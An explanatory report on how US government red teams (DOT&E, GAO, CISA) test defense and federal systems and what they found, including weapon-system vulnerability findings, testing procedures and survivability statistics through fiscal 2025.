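# What government cyber red teams found in US defense and federal systems

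## Who tests government systems, and how

A cyber red team is a group with permission to attack a computer system as an adversary would, to test the system's defenses and the people who run them. US government red teams have attacked the government's weapons, military networks and civilian agencies for more than two decades, and some of their findings are public. Most of the public accounts come from three bodies. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which refers to both the official and the office) oversees realistic testing at the Pentagon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies defend their networks and also tests them.

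People interested mainly in artificial intelligence have recently started reading this record. Some of them propose that government teams attack the companies that develop advanced AI models, to learn whether an intruder could copy the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model). Two decades of authorized attacks on government systems are probably the closest public precedent.

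### Vulnerabilities, controls and threat tiers

Most of the vocabulary appears in GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit of weapons under development. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to get into a system, or to damage its confidentiality (by reading information without permission), integrity (by altering information) or availability (by keeping rightful users from it). A security control is a safeguard against such harm. One common control is a firewall, which passes or blocks traffic according to a set of rules. Nobody can write a rule for every situation, and attackers look for the situations the rules missed, so an auditor who knows only that a system has a firewall knows fairly little about whether it would stop an attacker.

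Attackers can also combine several weaknesses, each of low or moderate risk on its own, into a serious attack. Security specialists call this chaining. Scoring weaknesses one at a time can miss it, which is one argument for letting a skilled team attack the whole system.

The Defense Department (its own recent documents say Department of War) sorts attackers into four threat tiers. In GAO's description they are roughly these:

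- Nascent: little or no organized capability, and no knowledge of the target beyond what is public.
- Limited: able to find and attack easily reached, unencrypted networks that run common operating systems, using publicly available tools.
- Moderate: able to use customized malicious software for wide-ranging intelligence collection, to reach more isolated networks, and in some cases to cause limited effects on critical defense networks.
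- Advanced: able to run long, complex operations that draw on several intelligence sources, reach high-value networks and exploit detailed knowledge of the target.

A test result means little unless the reader knows which tier of attacker the team was imitating. If a team working at the limited tier gets in, many real attackers could too, but if it fails, the test shows little about how the system would fare against an advanced attacker.

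The tester's starting position also matters, because a system can keep out remote users and still be vulnerable to someone with physical access. The Defense Department distinguishes an insider, who has an account and physical access, from a near-sider, who has physical access but no account. GAO's example of a near-sider is a visitor on a tour of a Navy ship. A remote user has neither an account nor physical access.

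### Stages of attack and tasks of defense

Several models of an intrusion use different names for the steps, but the general course is the same. The intruder first learns about the target and looks for a way in. An old weakness is often enough, because when a software maker publishes a fix (a "patch"), it also shows attackers what is wrong with every copy that lacks it. GAO cites the 2017 attack on the credit-reporting company Equifax, which exposed personal data on more than 145 million people. The patch had been available since March, but Equifax had not applied it when the attack came in mid-May.

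Intruders tend to enter wherever it is easiest, which may be far from anything valuable. They then move to other machines or gain greater privileges until they have full or partial control of the part that matters. Finally, they steal data, introduce false data, or stop the system from working. They may also wait for a useful moment before doing any of this, so an intruder may already control a network that is running normally.

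In 2013, attackers got into the retailer Target's network through a refrigeration, heating and air conditioning subcontractor. The payment system had no direct connection to the internet, but it reportedly shared a network with a non-payment system, and the attackers reached it that way. They took data on 41 million customers. A second public case is closer to what might happen to a weapon. In 2015, researchers entered a Jeep Cherokee through an internet-connected component, moved to the internal network that joins the car's main control units, and were able to shut off the engine and control the brakes. Aircraft, ships and missiles also join computers to machinery. They have more ways in than their operators may think, including radio and radar receivers and the removable drives that people plug into equipment with no internet connection.

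The defender has four tasks, which GAO drew from the test reports it read: protect, detect, respond and recover. Protecting a system means installing controls, ideally in layers so that an attacker has to defeat several ("defense in depth"), and doing routine work such as patching. No system is completely secure, so the owner also has to watch for intruders. Most systems keep logs, which are automatic records of activity. Someone who reads them might notice a run of failed log-ins from a distant place, which could indicate an intruder. Responding means ending the attack, and recovering means restoring whatever it degraded.

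Other lists include a fifth task, "identify," in which an organization works out what risks it faces. *Federal Cybersecurity*, a Congressional Research Service report (Jaikaran, 2021), puts this task first. GAO left it out because it concerns the organization as a whole rather than preventing or responding to a particular attack.

Testers try to examine all four tasks even when operators do badly at the second, detection. When operators failed to notice an attack, the test team told them about it to see how they would respond. A report that operators responded to a red team is therefore not evidence that they detected it.

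### The Defense Department's testers

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after years of embarrassing weapons failures, including the Sergeant York air-defense gun, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The office's charter is section 139 of *Title 10*, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces. The President appoints the director from civilian life with the Senate's consent, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The director is independent of all officials responsible for acquiring weapons, and may give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval.

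The statute also defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether typical military users could use the equipment in combat. The director has only an advisory role in developmental testing, which engineers do while they are still building a system. The services must promptly send the director the results of every operational test they conduct, and the director may require that observers attend. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, an online summary of the law, the director must also report to Congress by January 31 each year, with an unclassified version if needed. The latest such report, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), is dated March 2026.

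DOT&E mostly sets policy, reviews test plans and evaluates results, while five operational test agencies, most of them belonging to individual services, conduct the tests. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of its fiscal 2015 annual report, reports 33 cybersecurity tests that year of systems the department was acquiring. The tests have two phases, an open search for weaknesses and then a realistic attack on a unit at work, for which the test agencies need red teams. When these teams play the enemy in a test or a military exercise, the department calls them the cyber opposing force, or OPFOR. It uses "blue team" for penetration testers and other assessors who do not play an enemy.

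The Department of Defense restricts who may form a red team. An older directive had the National Security Agency set up a certification program for red teams, and certified teams are the core of the opposing force. The current rules are in the department's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), an instruction that took effect in January 2024. According to ExecutiveGov, it defines a red team as a multidisciplinary group with authority to emulate a potential adversary's attack capabilities. The instruction also covers, among other things, how the department prioritizes requests for red teams and how the teams report what they find. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024) traces the instruction partly to a March 2020 audit by the department's inspector general, its internal but independent auditor, which found gaps in the guidance for the teams.

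In addition to the work on weapons under development, Congress directed DOT&E to assess networks and missions already in service. The Cyber Assessment Program has done this since fiscal 2003, mainly during major exercises. In fiscal 2023, the program assessed four of the services and nine combatant commands (the joint headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport), according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*. DOT&E pays for the red teams and for separate assessment teams, from the test agencies and federally funded research centers, who analyze what happened and write it up.

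In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense cut DOT&E to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ordered it to drop any function that the law did not require (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). POGO put the reduction at more than half the staff and reported that the office planned operational testing for 152 programs, down from 251. A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programs. The Cyber Assessment Program survived the cuts, and DOT&E's *Leadership* page still listed a deputy director for it in mid-2026. Later test results will probably come from less oversight than earlier ones, which would make results harder to compare across years.

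### Civilian agencies and the auditors

Since January 2021, section 3553(b)(7) of Title 44 of the U.S. Code has let the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, hunt for threats and vulnerabilities in federal systems "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies". Under this power, CISA could test a large civilian department unannounced, but not a warship. The power excludes national security systems, which include those used for intelligence work, the command of military forces and equipment integral to a weapon. It also excludes other military or intelligence systems whose compromise would have a debilitating effect on the mission.

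In practice, "no notice" has meant that the defenders were not told about the test. During one such test of a large civilian agency, CISA kept a few "trusted agents" inside the agency informed, and it published its account in coordination with the agency (CISA, 2024).

Inspectors general are a second source of evidence. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires an independent evaluation of each agency's security program every year, which the agency's inspector general normally carries out. Under section 3555 of the U.S. Code, the director of the White House budget office summarizes the results for Congress. Evaluators mainly review whether an agency has the right policies and controls and applies them, although some inspectors general also have people try to break in to the agency's systems.

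GAO often relies on tests run by others. It ran none itself for its 2018 audit of weapons, but read reports of assessments done between 2012 and 2017 and interviewed officials from the military test organizations, the National Security Agency and nine weapons programs. It chose the nine to represent each service and to include heavily connected systems, so their officials' opinions can't be generalized to all programs. GAO also kept some examples vague so that readers couldn't identify the weapon, and the Defense Department reviewed the text before its release. The audit provides an overview of many tests from an organization that answers to Congress and runs no weapons programs.

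### Who gives permission, and who sees the results

| Kind of test | Who attacks | Who is attacked | Who agrees to it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test of a new weapon or system | Certified red teams, working with a test agency | The system, the unit using it and its network defenders | The program manager, who cooperates in the open phase; network authorities, through ground rules | The program, DOT&E, the Secretary of Defense, Congress |
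| Cyber Assessment Program | Certified red teams playing the enemy | A combatant command or service, on its live networks | The command or service, through ground rules | The command or service, in a classified report; Congress and the public, in summary |
| CISA red-team assessment | CISA's own team | A civilian agency | Nobody has to | The agency; the public, if CISA issues an advisory |
| Inspector general's evaluation | The inspector general's staff or contractors, if the work includes an attack | The inspector general's own agency | FISMA requires the evaluation | The agency, the budget office, Congress |

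The permissions in the fourth column affect what a test can find. Military red teams need written authority, usually called ground rules, to operate on a network. DOT&E complained in its fiscal 2015 report that drafting separate rules for each event, network and team had delayed tests. By then, the two commands covering the Pacific and North America had approved standing rules that let red teams work in their theaters without being tied to a particular exercise. The people in charge of an exercise can also limit the attack, and DOT&E reported that they seldom let it go as far as an advanced adversary would.

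Permission to test has been hardest to get where a private company owns the system. The Defense Department keeps a growing share of its data, some of it classified, in commercial clouds, which are computers that outside companies own and run. In its fiscal 2015 report, DOT&E called for contracts and regulations that would allow independent testing of these services. Eight years later, DOT&E reported that the department still could not assess for itself how well commercial clouds would survive an attack, because it had limited access to the companies' proprietary infrastructure. By then, the department's main cloud contracts and recent legislation both required such tests.

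## Cooperative vulnerability assessments and adversarial assessments

The Pentagon's operational cybersecurity tests have had two phases since August 2014. In a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers search openly for weaknesses with help from the office that is buying the system. In an adversarial assessment, testers attack a unit at work.

DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014), a memorandum to the test agencies, replaced an earlier six-step process. It covered any system under DOT&E's oversight that could send or receive digital information, even if only by removable drive. A system with a direct or indirect two-way connection to an outside network had to go through both assessments. For other systems, the test agency proposed how much testing to do and DOT&E approved it case by case. The system included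 the operators, the maintainers and their training as well as the hardware and software, so an operator giving away a password counted as a system weakness, like a missing patch.

### The cooperative assessment

DOT&E defined the cooperative vulnerability assessment as an "overt and cooperative examination" meant to identify every significant vulnerability in the system and the risk that someone could exploit it. Its findings can also substitute for a real attacker's reconnaissance.

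In a cooperative vulnerability assessment, everyone involved knows about the test. The testers review the system's architecture, configuration, policies and known vulnerabilities. They also inspect the equipment, interview staff, run automated scans, try to crack passwords and attempt intrusions. DOT&E wanted them to do this in the setting where the system would operate, with typical operators and administrators at work.

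The main result is a list of vulnerabilities, each with a severity code. For each attempted intrusion, the testers also record the technique, the starting point, the time taken, whether it worked and how difficult it was. A low-difficulty technique requires no formal training or material support, a medium-difficulty technique requires some of both, and a high-difficulty technique requires state-of-the-art training and ample support, such as a nation state could provide. The difficulty grade applies to the technique, not the team, so if a very skilled team gets in with a low-difficulty technique, many less skilled attackers could probably do the same from that starting point.

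A cooperative assessment can't show whether defenders would notice a real intruder, because the testers don't hide from them. It also can't show whether an intrusion would affect the mission. Because the testers have so much help, they may find weaknesses that an outsider would take a long time to find or miss entirely.

### The adversarial assessment

The adversarial assessment measures "the ability of a unit equipped with a system to support its missions" during a realistic cyberattack. A test agency runs it with a certified red team, which tries both to break into the system and to harm the mission. Typical users, local defenders and the more distant organizations that defend the wider network also take part.

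The program office and the test agency know about the attack in advance. DOT&E's 2014 procedures had no rule on whether the defenders should know. Since the attack comes during a scheduled test, the defenders may well expect one, which could make them more alert than usual.

The red team may do its own reconnaissance. It may also use whatever findings it needs from the cooperative assessment, either because time is short or because the testers want it to try every critical vulnerability. When it uses those findings, its speed is weak evidence of how quickly an outsider could get in.

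The testers record how long the defenders took to detect each intrusion and to counter it, and how long the unit took to restore what it had lost. The most important result is the effect on the mission. Where possible, testers express this effect in the measures they already use to judge the system, such as the share of tasks completed on time. Where they can't measure it directly, independent experts rate it minor, major or severe.

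An adversarial assessment doesn't produce a full list of weaknesses, because the red team needs only a few that work. If the red team fails, the test shows only that the unit withstood one team using certain routes for a limited time. A later section discusses how far these limits weaken conclusions about real attackers.

### The rules since 2018

In April 2018, DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2018) replaced the 2014 memorandum of the same name but kept both assessments. In May, DOT&E's planning guidance, *Cybersecurity OT&E* (2018), described an advanced threat as "appropriate for all systems", whereas the 2014 procedures had asked for whatever threat the intelligence agencies had validated. The guidance also let test agencies build either assessment from several smaller events.

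The current rules for operational tests are in the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a manual that took effect on December 9, 2024 and cancelled the 2018 memorandum. The manual treats cyberattack as one threat among several, alongside physical weapons, electromagnetic attack, and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Both kinds of test survive in it, with somewhat different definitions:

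- Cooperative testing is an attempt to get around or defeat a system's protections, under conditions that the testers and the owner of the system or mission define, to find "mission critical vulnerabilities".
- Adversarial testing looks for mission-critical vulnerabilities in the system, and in the other systems it works with, while a unit carries out its mission against an emulated adversary.

On paper, cooperative testing now has a narrower aim than it did in 2014, when it was meant to find all significant vulnerabilities. Programs first assess the risks to the mission and then decide which components to test. They repeat cooperative testing for each acquisition decision, but whether they repeat adversarial testing depends on which acquisition route the department uses. In operational tests, the attackers must represent both the adversary's most likely course of action and its most dangerous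 one.

A newer manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), covers developmental tests, which can mix cooperative and adversarial methods in one event. This practice is often called purple teaming. These tests do not replace the operational tests.

### Where the attacker starts

What a red team tests depends on whether it starts as an insider, a near-sider or a remote user. A team that starts as an insider tests how well the system limits what a legitimate user can do. A near-sider has no account and faces locked cabinets, data ports and log-in screens. A remote user must first get past the outer defenses.

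Starting a team inside saves time and is reasonable for testing what happens after an intruder gets in. But success from inside does not show that a remote user could have got that far, and a system that withstands an attack from outside may still be vulnerable to its own staff. DOT&E's 2014 procedures called for several routes of intrusion in each adversarial assessment, partly to learn how the system's vulnerability varied with the route.

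The three positions leave out a common case, an attacker who has an account but no physical access. A remote attacker who steals a password can do much of what an insider can do from a keyboard, so the positions describe where an attack begins better than how it continues.

### One invented system in both assessments

Suppose the Army is buying a system called Ledger that brigades use to order fuel from a depot. (Ledger and its results are invented.) Clerks enter orders at terminals, a server sends them to the depot over a military network, and technicians maintain the server with a laptop. The Army requires 90 percent of deliveries to arrive within 12 hours of the order.

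In the cooperative assessment, the testers get network diagrams, several kinds of account and the administrators' time. After two weeks they report four weaknesses:

- The maintenance laptop still has its factory password.
- The server lacks a patch that its maker has already published.
- Any clerk can change another unit's orders.
- The server logs such changes, but nobody reads the logs.

The program office changes the password, installs the patch and assigns an administrator to read the logs each morning. Testers confirm that the first two fixes work. Limiting what clerks can change would mean rewriting part of the software, which would take a year, so the office accepts that risk for now.

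Four months later, a brigade spends three days in the field ordering fuel through Ledger while a red team attacks. One part of the team begins as a near-sider and another as a remote user. The minimum data that DOT&E specified in 2014 might look like this:

| What the testers record | Ledger's result |
|---|---|
| Protect | The near-sider failed to get into the laptop. The remote user gained a clerk's account after 6 hours, by a low-difficulty technique, and changed other units' orders. |
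| Detect | 20 hours after the intrusion, when a fuel truck arrived half empty and a sergeant complained |
| React | Defenders closed the account 3 hours after detecting the intrusion. |
| Restore | The brigade had correct orders again 5 hours after that. |
| Mission effect | On-time deliveries fell to 71 percent, from 94 percent without an attack. |

The judgment is that the brigade could not do its job to the required standard under this attack. Two of the repairs held, but the team got through by combining a stolen account with the weakness that the program office had decided not to fix. If the brigade had routinely confirmed large orders by telephone, the same intrusion might have done little harm, which would have changed the judgment on the mission even though the technical weaknesses were the same.

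### Time to fix what the testers find

In its 2018 guidance, DOT&E said the cooperative assessment should come early enough for the program to deal with vulnerabilities before the adversarial assessment, but late enough that the findings are still useful in planning the attack. If the red team had attacked Ledger a week after the cooperative assessment, it could have used the old password and the missing patch, and the Army would have learned little new. After three years, changes in the software and the threat would have made the list of weaknesses out of date.

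Programs have often failed to leave that time. DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity*, a chapter of its fiscal 2014 annual report, describes programs that planned poorly for cyber testing and so lacked the time to do an adequate cooperative assessment, make repairs and then do well in the adversarial one. The poor planning also made it harder for test teams to schedule their work across programs. A bad result from a rushed program is accurate for the system as tested, but it doesn't show how the system would do after repairs.

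The problem was still there seven years later. In slides on the website of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, Standard (2021) judged that execution and resources for cyber testing "continue to be poor or too late". The slides also list excuses gathered from the test agencies, including that DOT&E's memorandum did not bind programs outside the office's oversight.

The Department of War's 2026 manual prescribes a "test-fix-test approach" during development so that programs repair flaws earlier. It directs programs to finish verifying fixes before the final review that clears a system for operational testing. Testers must also check that a fix has not introduced a new weakness. If programs follow the manual, operational red teams should find fewer flaws that someone could have found years earlier.

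### Persistent and advanced opposing forces

An exercise may end before a red team has had time to act like a patient intruder. DOT&E addressed this with the persistent cyber opposing force, a group of certified red teams permitted to operate all year in the theaters of commands that agree to it. The Pacific and North American commands adopted standing ground rules written for this force, and Strategic Command and Cyber Command approved such rules in fiscal 2014. The Army's Threat Systems Management Office manages the daily work and checks that the teams behave as real adversaries would.

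The teams report the vulnerabilities they find, help the network's owners fix them and later check that the fixes worked. They can also support tests of new systems. In its fiscal 2015 report, DOT&E noted that the persistent force supported such tests faster than an ordinary red team could have, because it had already done reconnaissance and established access. That saves scarce labor, but a test that begins from existing access shows less about how hard it is to get in. DOT&E did not expect the savings to keep up with the growing demand for red teams.

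By fiscal 2015, DOT&E thought that red teams' tools and skills were falling behind those of the most capable states. The teams had little time to learn new tools between events, and the department's normal purchasing process made advanced ones hard to get. DOT&E therefore created the advanced cyber opposing force, through which developers of advanced tools and specialists in advanced techniques help the persistent force plan and carry out its operations.

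In one fiscal 2015 exercise, the persistent force could not get past a network's defenses with publicly known techniques. It got through after the advanced force supplied capabilities from two developers. DOT&E justified this help partly by saying that the intelligence agencies believed the adversary being represented had more advanced tools. If a red team were not limited to the kinds of tools its adversary is thought to have, it could keep adding better ones until it won, and its success would reveal little about that adversary.

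### Simulated effects and cyber ranges

In fiscal 2014, the commanders in charge of exercises mostly limited red teams to gaining access and taking information. They usually did not let the opposing force use what it had stolen to influence the exercise. According to DOT&E, commanders had many other training goals and feared that cyberattacks would distract from or even prevent them. Copying a file usually leaves a network running, but shutting down a server or corrupting its data may not. Safety also rules out some attacks on working equipment.

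One substitute is a "white card", a simulated event that testers introduce. They might tell operators that a server has failed and watch how they respond. DOT&E allowed white cards when a system was too fragile or too important to attack, or when the red team could not get in but the testers still wanted to see how the unit would react. A white card can therefore provide good evidence about recovery without showing whether an attacker could have caused the failure. DOT&E wanted testers to use white cards only when necessary.

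Another option is a cyber range, a closed environment in which a team can damage a realistic copy of a network or system. In fiscal 2015 the Defense Department had four ranges for classified training and testing. Testers also used laboratories and test sites. DOT&E worked with a Navy red team and several Navy facilities to learn how widely and for how long a cyberattack would affect Aegis, the combat system on many Navy warships. It also planned four events of increasing complexity with the Missile Defense Agency.

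Results from a cyber range depend on how closely it copies the real network, and a copy may lack the odd connections and careless practices found on a working one. DOT&E's 2018 guidance therefore required test agencies to verify and accredit a range before relying on it for an adversarial assessment. Range capacity was also limited, and demand for repeatable events already exceeded supply in fiscal 2014.

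Testers can also use the two substitutes together. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E and the Joint Staff built an environment for attacking the systems that give commanders a shared picture of a battle. They recorded the effects so that operators in training exercises could face simulated damage based on a real attack.

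## Test results for weapon systems under development

Between 2012 and 2017, Defense Department testers found serious cyber flaws in almost every major weapon program that went through operational testing, usually with simple methods. GAO's 2018 audit, the fullest public account, called these flaws "mission-critical". The audit covered programs that the department expected to spend more than $480 million developing or $2.79 billion buying, in fiscal 2014 dollars. These programs included aircraft, ships, combat vehicles, radios and satellites.

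GAO worked from test reports on selected weapons and interviews at nine program offices. It did not publish how many reports it read or how many programs had no mission-critical flaw, so there is no public percentage for its finding that "nearly all" programs had one. Each example describes one weapon on one date, and the program may have fixed the flaw before the weapon reached troops. GAO made no recommendations but said it would keep evaluating the subject.

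DOT&E had reached much the same conclusion after its specialists observed tests and reviewed data in fiscal 2014 for 21 systems that the department was buying. It reported significant vulnerabilities in nearly every program tested and critical ones in most. Testers found nearly all of the vulnerabilities with novice or intermediate techniques and never needed advanced ones.

This confirmation is only partly independent, because fiscal 2014 falls within the period GAO reviewed and the two organizations probably read some of the same test reports. But they have different jobs, and they agreed about both the methods and the flaws. GAO placed the testers' tools and techniques between the nascent and moderate threat tiers, so many real attackers could probably have done much the same.

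### Access and control

One two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and took full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Defense Department test official told GAO that such timings are not a useful measure of cybersecurity. The official said it hardly matters whether a password lasts a few hours or a few days, because a determined adversary could spend months or years on a break-in. GAO kept the nine-second example to show how easily the team got in, but said it was not a measure of the system's overall security.

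The official is right about patient attackers, against whom even a password that took a week to crack would offer little protection. But a password that can be cracked in nine seconds also offers little protection against impatient attackers, who are much more common. A bigger problem with both timings is that GAO did not give the teams' starting positions.

Some programs did better, including one weapon that satisfactorily kept out remote users, though not insiders or near-siders. That is an achievement, but the possibility of stolen passwords makes it less reassuring.

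Once inside, teams often moved through the system and gained greater privileges until they controlled part or all of it. One team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Another made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. The message did no harm, but a team that can do this might also be able to display false information. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes. Operators mostly failed to notice the intrusions, as a later section describes.

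Most of the weaknesses were ordinary. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default passwords, which the testers found on the internet. Several teams also got past security controls with free information or software. One weapon limited users to the functions their jobs required but did not encrypt its internal communications, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and use them to gain greater access.

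In a few tests, merely scanning a weapon system caused parts of it to shut down, and one test ended because the team's scan raised safety concerns. Scanning is a basic step that most attackers would take, and it requires little knowledge. An attacker could have disrupted one of these weapons by accident just by scanning it.

The tests did not examine every part of the weapons, so they may have missed some flaws. The reports that GAO read generally left out industrial control systems, which are computers that run machinery such as a ship's engines or fire suppression equipment. They also generally left out devices with no internet connection, and none covered counterfeit parts. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which was off-limits to the test team. Another team could not attack through classified networks because of security concerns.

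Other weapons had not yet had a cybersecurity test. Some were too early in development, and some had entered service before the department took such testing seriously. For others, officials feared that a test would interfere with operations. GAO noted that an untested system is not necessarily more or less secure than a tested one, so the finding about "nearly all" weapons applies only to those that testers attacked. Congress had ordered the department to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system, including those already in service, by the end of 2019.

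### Known flaws that programs had not fixed

Program offices already knew about some of the vulnerabilities that testers exploited. In one case, the program had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Officials told GAO that they had worked out a solution but that it had not been put in place, which they attributed to contractor error. In a second case, the test team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

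Two cases are too few to show how common such neglect was. DOT&E's account for fiscal 2014 is more favorable to the program offices. Managers had worked to resolve vulnerabilities found in earlier years, DOT&E reported, but new tests then uncovered new ones. If that was typical, many programs were fixing individual flaws in systems that had many more.

Fixing a weapon can also be slow and expensive. DOT&E reported that past fixes had required changes to system architecture, hardware, software, training and operating procedures. Officials from one program told GAO that they were supposed to apply patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months. Testing matters more for an aircraft or missile than for an email system, because a bad patch could be catastrophic. Weapons are also spread around the world, and some can receive new software only when they return to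 particular places. A weapon may therefore operate for a long time with a publicly known flaw.

### Weapons designed without cybersecurity requirements

In fiscal 2014, as in the year before, DOT&E said that programs could have found or fixed the significant vulnerabilities earlier in development. GAO said this hadn't happened because the Defense Department had spent years protecting its networks and ordinary information systems, such as accounting systems, while paying little attention to weapons. Officials and outside experts said this changed around 2014.

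Before then, many weapons had no high-level cybersecurity requirement when their programs began. The department's most important requirements for a weapon, called "key performance parameters", drive the design and give reviewers a standard for judging progress. Under the main requirements policy, programs did not have to make the ability to survive a cyberattack one of these parameters. The department also compared possible designs for new weapons without considering whether one would be easier to attack than another.

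According to DOT&E and the services' test agencies, some program offices resisted testing, arguing that testers should not evaluate them against a requirement they had never received. Test officials also said that many people in the department did not believe cybersecurity applied to weapons.

Secrecy may have helped the same mistakes recur. Some experts told GAO that designers could reuse a flawed design in a new system because they did not know it had made another system vulnerable. Officials who assessed weapons for the Office of the Secretary of Defense could not tell other programs about the specific vulnerabilities they learned of.

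The 2012–2017 results can show only a limited amount about newer weapons, because weapons take so long to develop that the tests mostly covered designs from before the department changed its policies. GAO thought that the changes were a step in the right direction but that it was too early to know whether they had worked. Many years could pass before weapons designed under the new requirements reached operational testing. Even then, a newer weapon could be at risk if it connected to or relied on an older one.

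### DOT&E's judgments from fiscal 2016 to 2025

DOT&E has published more recent totals, but they cover more than cybersecurity. DOT&E judges whether a system is "survivable" against threats including cyberattack, physical weapons and electromagnetic attack. It also judges whether the testing was adequate. The figures below come from the *Executive Summary* chapter of its fiscal 2024 annual report and from its fiscal 2025 report.

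| DOT&E's judgment | Fiscal 2016–2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing adequate | 167 of 252 (66%) | 18 of 28 (64%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| Testing partly adequate | 61 (24%) | 4 (14%) | 6 (23%) |
| Testing not adequate | 24 (10%) | 6 (21%) | 4 (15%) |
| System survivable | 37 of 121 (31%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| System partly survivable | 33 (27%) | 2 (18%) | 2 (17%) |
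| System not survivable | 51 (42%) | 6 (55%) | 4 (33%) |

The rise to 50 percent survivable in fiscal 2025 is weak evidence of improvement. If the true rate had stayed at about 30 percent, six or more of 12 systems would still be survivable about one time in eight by chance. The 12 may also be an unusual group, because DOT&E published 28 system evaluations that year and in 10 of them lacked the data to make at least one of its main judgments.

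DOT&E attributed the fiscal 2025 shortfalls in survivability mainly to cyber vulnerabilities, as it had for the eight years through fiscal 2023. But testers used cyberattacks more often than any other kind of threat, at least as of fiscal 2024. Cyber vulnerabilities may therefore stand out among the failures partly because testers looked for them so often.

The 50 percent figure and the fiscal 2014 result measure different things, so together they don't show that weapons went from nearly all vulnerable to half secure. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E reported how many programs had significant vulnerabilities. The 50 percent figure is based on judgments of survivability, and a system with significant vulnerabilities can still be survivable if its users can complete their mission under attack. The public totals don't show how many of the survivable systems had such vulnerabilities.

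The adequacy figures were steadier, with about a third of the evaluations in each period resting on testing that DOT&E considered partly or wholly inadequate. It judged the testing wholly inadequate in 10 of 54 evaluations over the last two years, compared with 24 of 252 before, but these numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance. The judgments cover all operational and live-fire testing, so many of the shortcomings had nothing to do with cyber. In fiscal 2024, however, the reasons for inadequate ratings included a failure to test against all relevant threats, including cyber threats. In fiscal 2025, the limitations DOT&E found included networks or subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers. GAO had reported similar limitations in 2018.

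DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report recommended cyber assessments of supply chains and of "software factories", the shared sets of tools developers use to build and update a system's software. An attacker who got into one of these might be able to alter a weapon's software before it reaches the weapon. DOT&E also recommended collecting cyber data on weapons in service, because their ability to survive an attack can change after the operational test.

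### Tests that come too late

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the department's most expensive programs and relies partly on a questionnaire to program offices. On cybersecurity, it mainly reports whether programs tested at the recommended time. It does not report what the testers found, so it doesn't show whether weapons have become harder to break into.

Fewer major programs completed key cybersecurity assessments before the relevant program events than in the previous year. GAO also looked at programs on the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for building prototypes or fielding equipment within five years. Only 4 of 19 had completed the recommended assessments, or planned to, before moving to another acquisition route, compared with 3 of 12 a year earlier.

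Several programs told GAO that they had done other cybersecurity tests, or would do them, later than the guidance recommended. GAO considered any testing a positive step. GAO judged the programs against guidance from February 2020, which the department has since replaced.

The program developing the B-52H bomber's new radar planned to start production in fiscal 2026 and hold two key cybersecurity tests afterward. GAO judged that this sequence increased the risk to the software during production. The Air Force plans to install the radar on all 76 of the bombers and fly them through the 2050s.

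Program officials say that the old radar is becoming unsustainable and that the new one is a mature design already used on some fighters. That argument is reasonable for the radar itself but weaker for its integration into a bomber. The officials themselves rated software development and integration a moderate risk because there was not enough time to mature the combined software. GAO also criticized the bomber's engine replacement program for planning cybersecurity tests after production begins. It noted that late testing makes vulnerabilities harder to fix because less time and money remain before deployment.

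By fiscal 2024, the services had approved 97 programs for the middle-tier acquisition route, and DOT&E had received test strategies for 45 of them. It certified 37 as appropriate and 8 as inappropriate. The 8 fell short mostly because the programs had not provided enough resources to evaluate performance in realistic conditions, including under cyberattack. The other 52 strategies were still in development or unavailable to DOT&E. Some of those programs may have been too new to have a strategy, so not all 52 were necessarily avoiding oversight.

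### Full deployment without the cyber data

The Air Force approved the Deliberate and Crisis Action Planning and Execution System (DCAPES) for full deployment even though its testers had not collected the data needed to judge it. Planners use DCAPES to work out which people and equipment to send to commanders around the world. The system also tracks deployed personnel and exchanges data with other command systems. An intruder might learn where forces were going by reading its data, or disrupt their deployment by altering the data.

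DOT&E's *Deliberate and Crisis Action Planning and Execution System (DCAPES) Increment 2B*, a chapter of the fiscal 2025 report, reports that the Air Force's operational test agency tested the system from February to September 2024 under a plan that DOT&E had approved with conditions. The agency departed from the plan and collected only surveys, which it did not give to a representative sample of users and mission owners. Surveys can't measure whether an attacker could break in. DOT&E concluded that it could not assess the system's effectiveness, suitability or ability to survive a cyberattack.

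In December 2024, the Air Force approved full deployment. The program then moved to an acquisition route for software, as the Air Force had planned since October 2023, and the program office chose a different test organization for the next phase. DOT&E stopped overseeing the program in July 2025. By then the program was releasing improvements every quarter after developmental testing and planned no major upgrades. DOT&E recommended that the new test organization continue to assess the releases.

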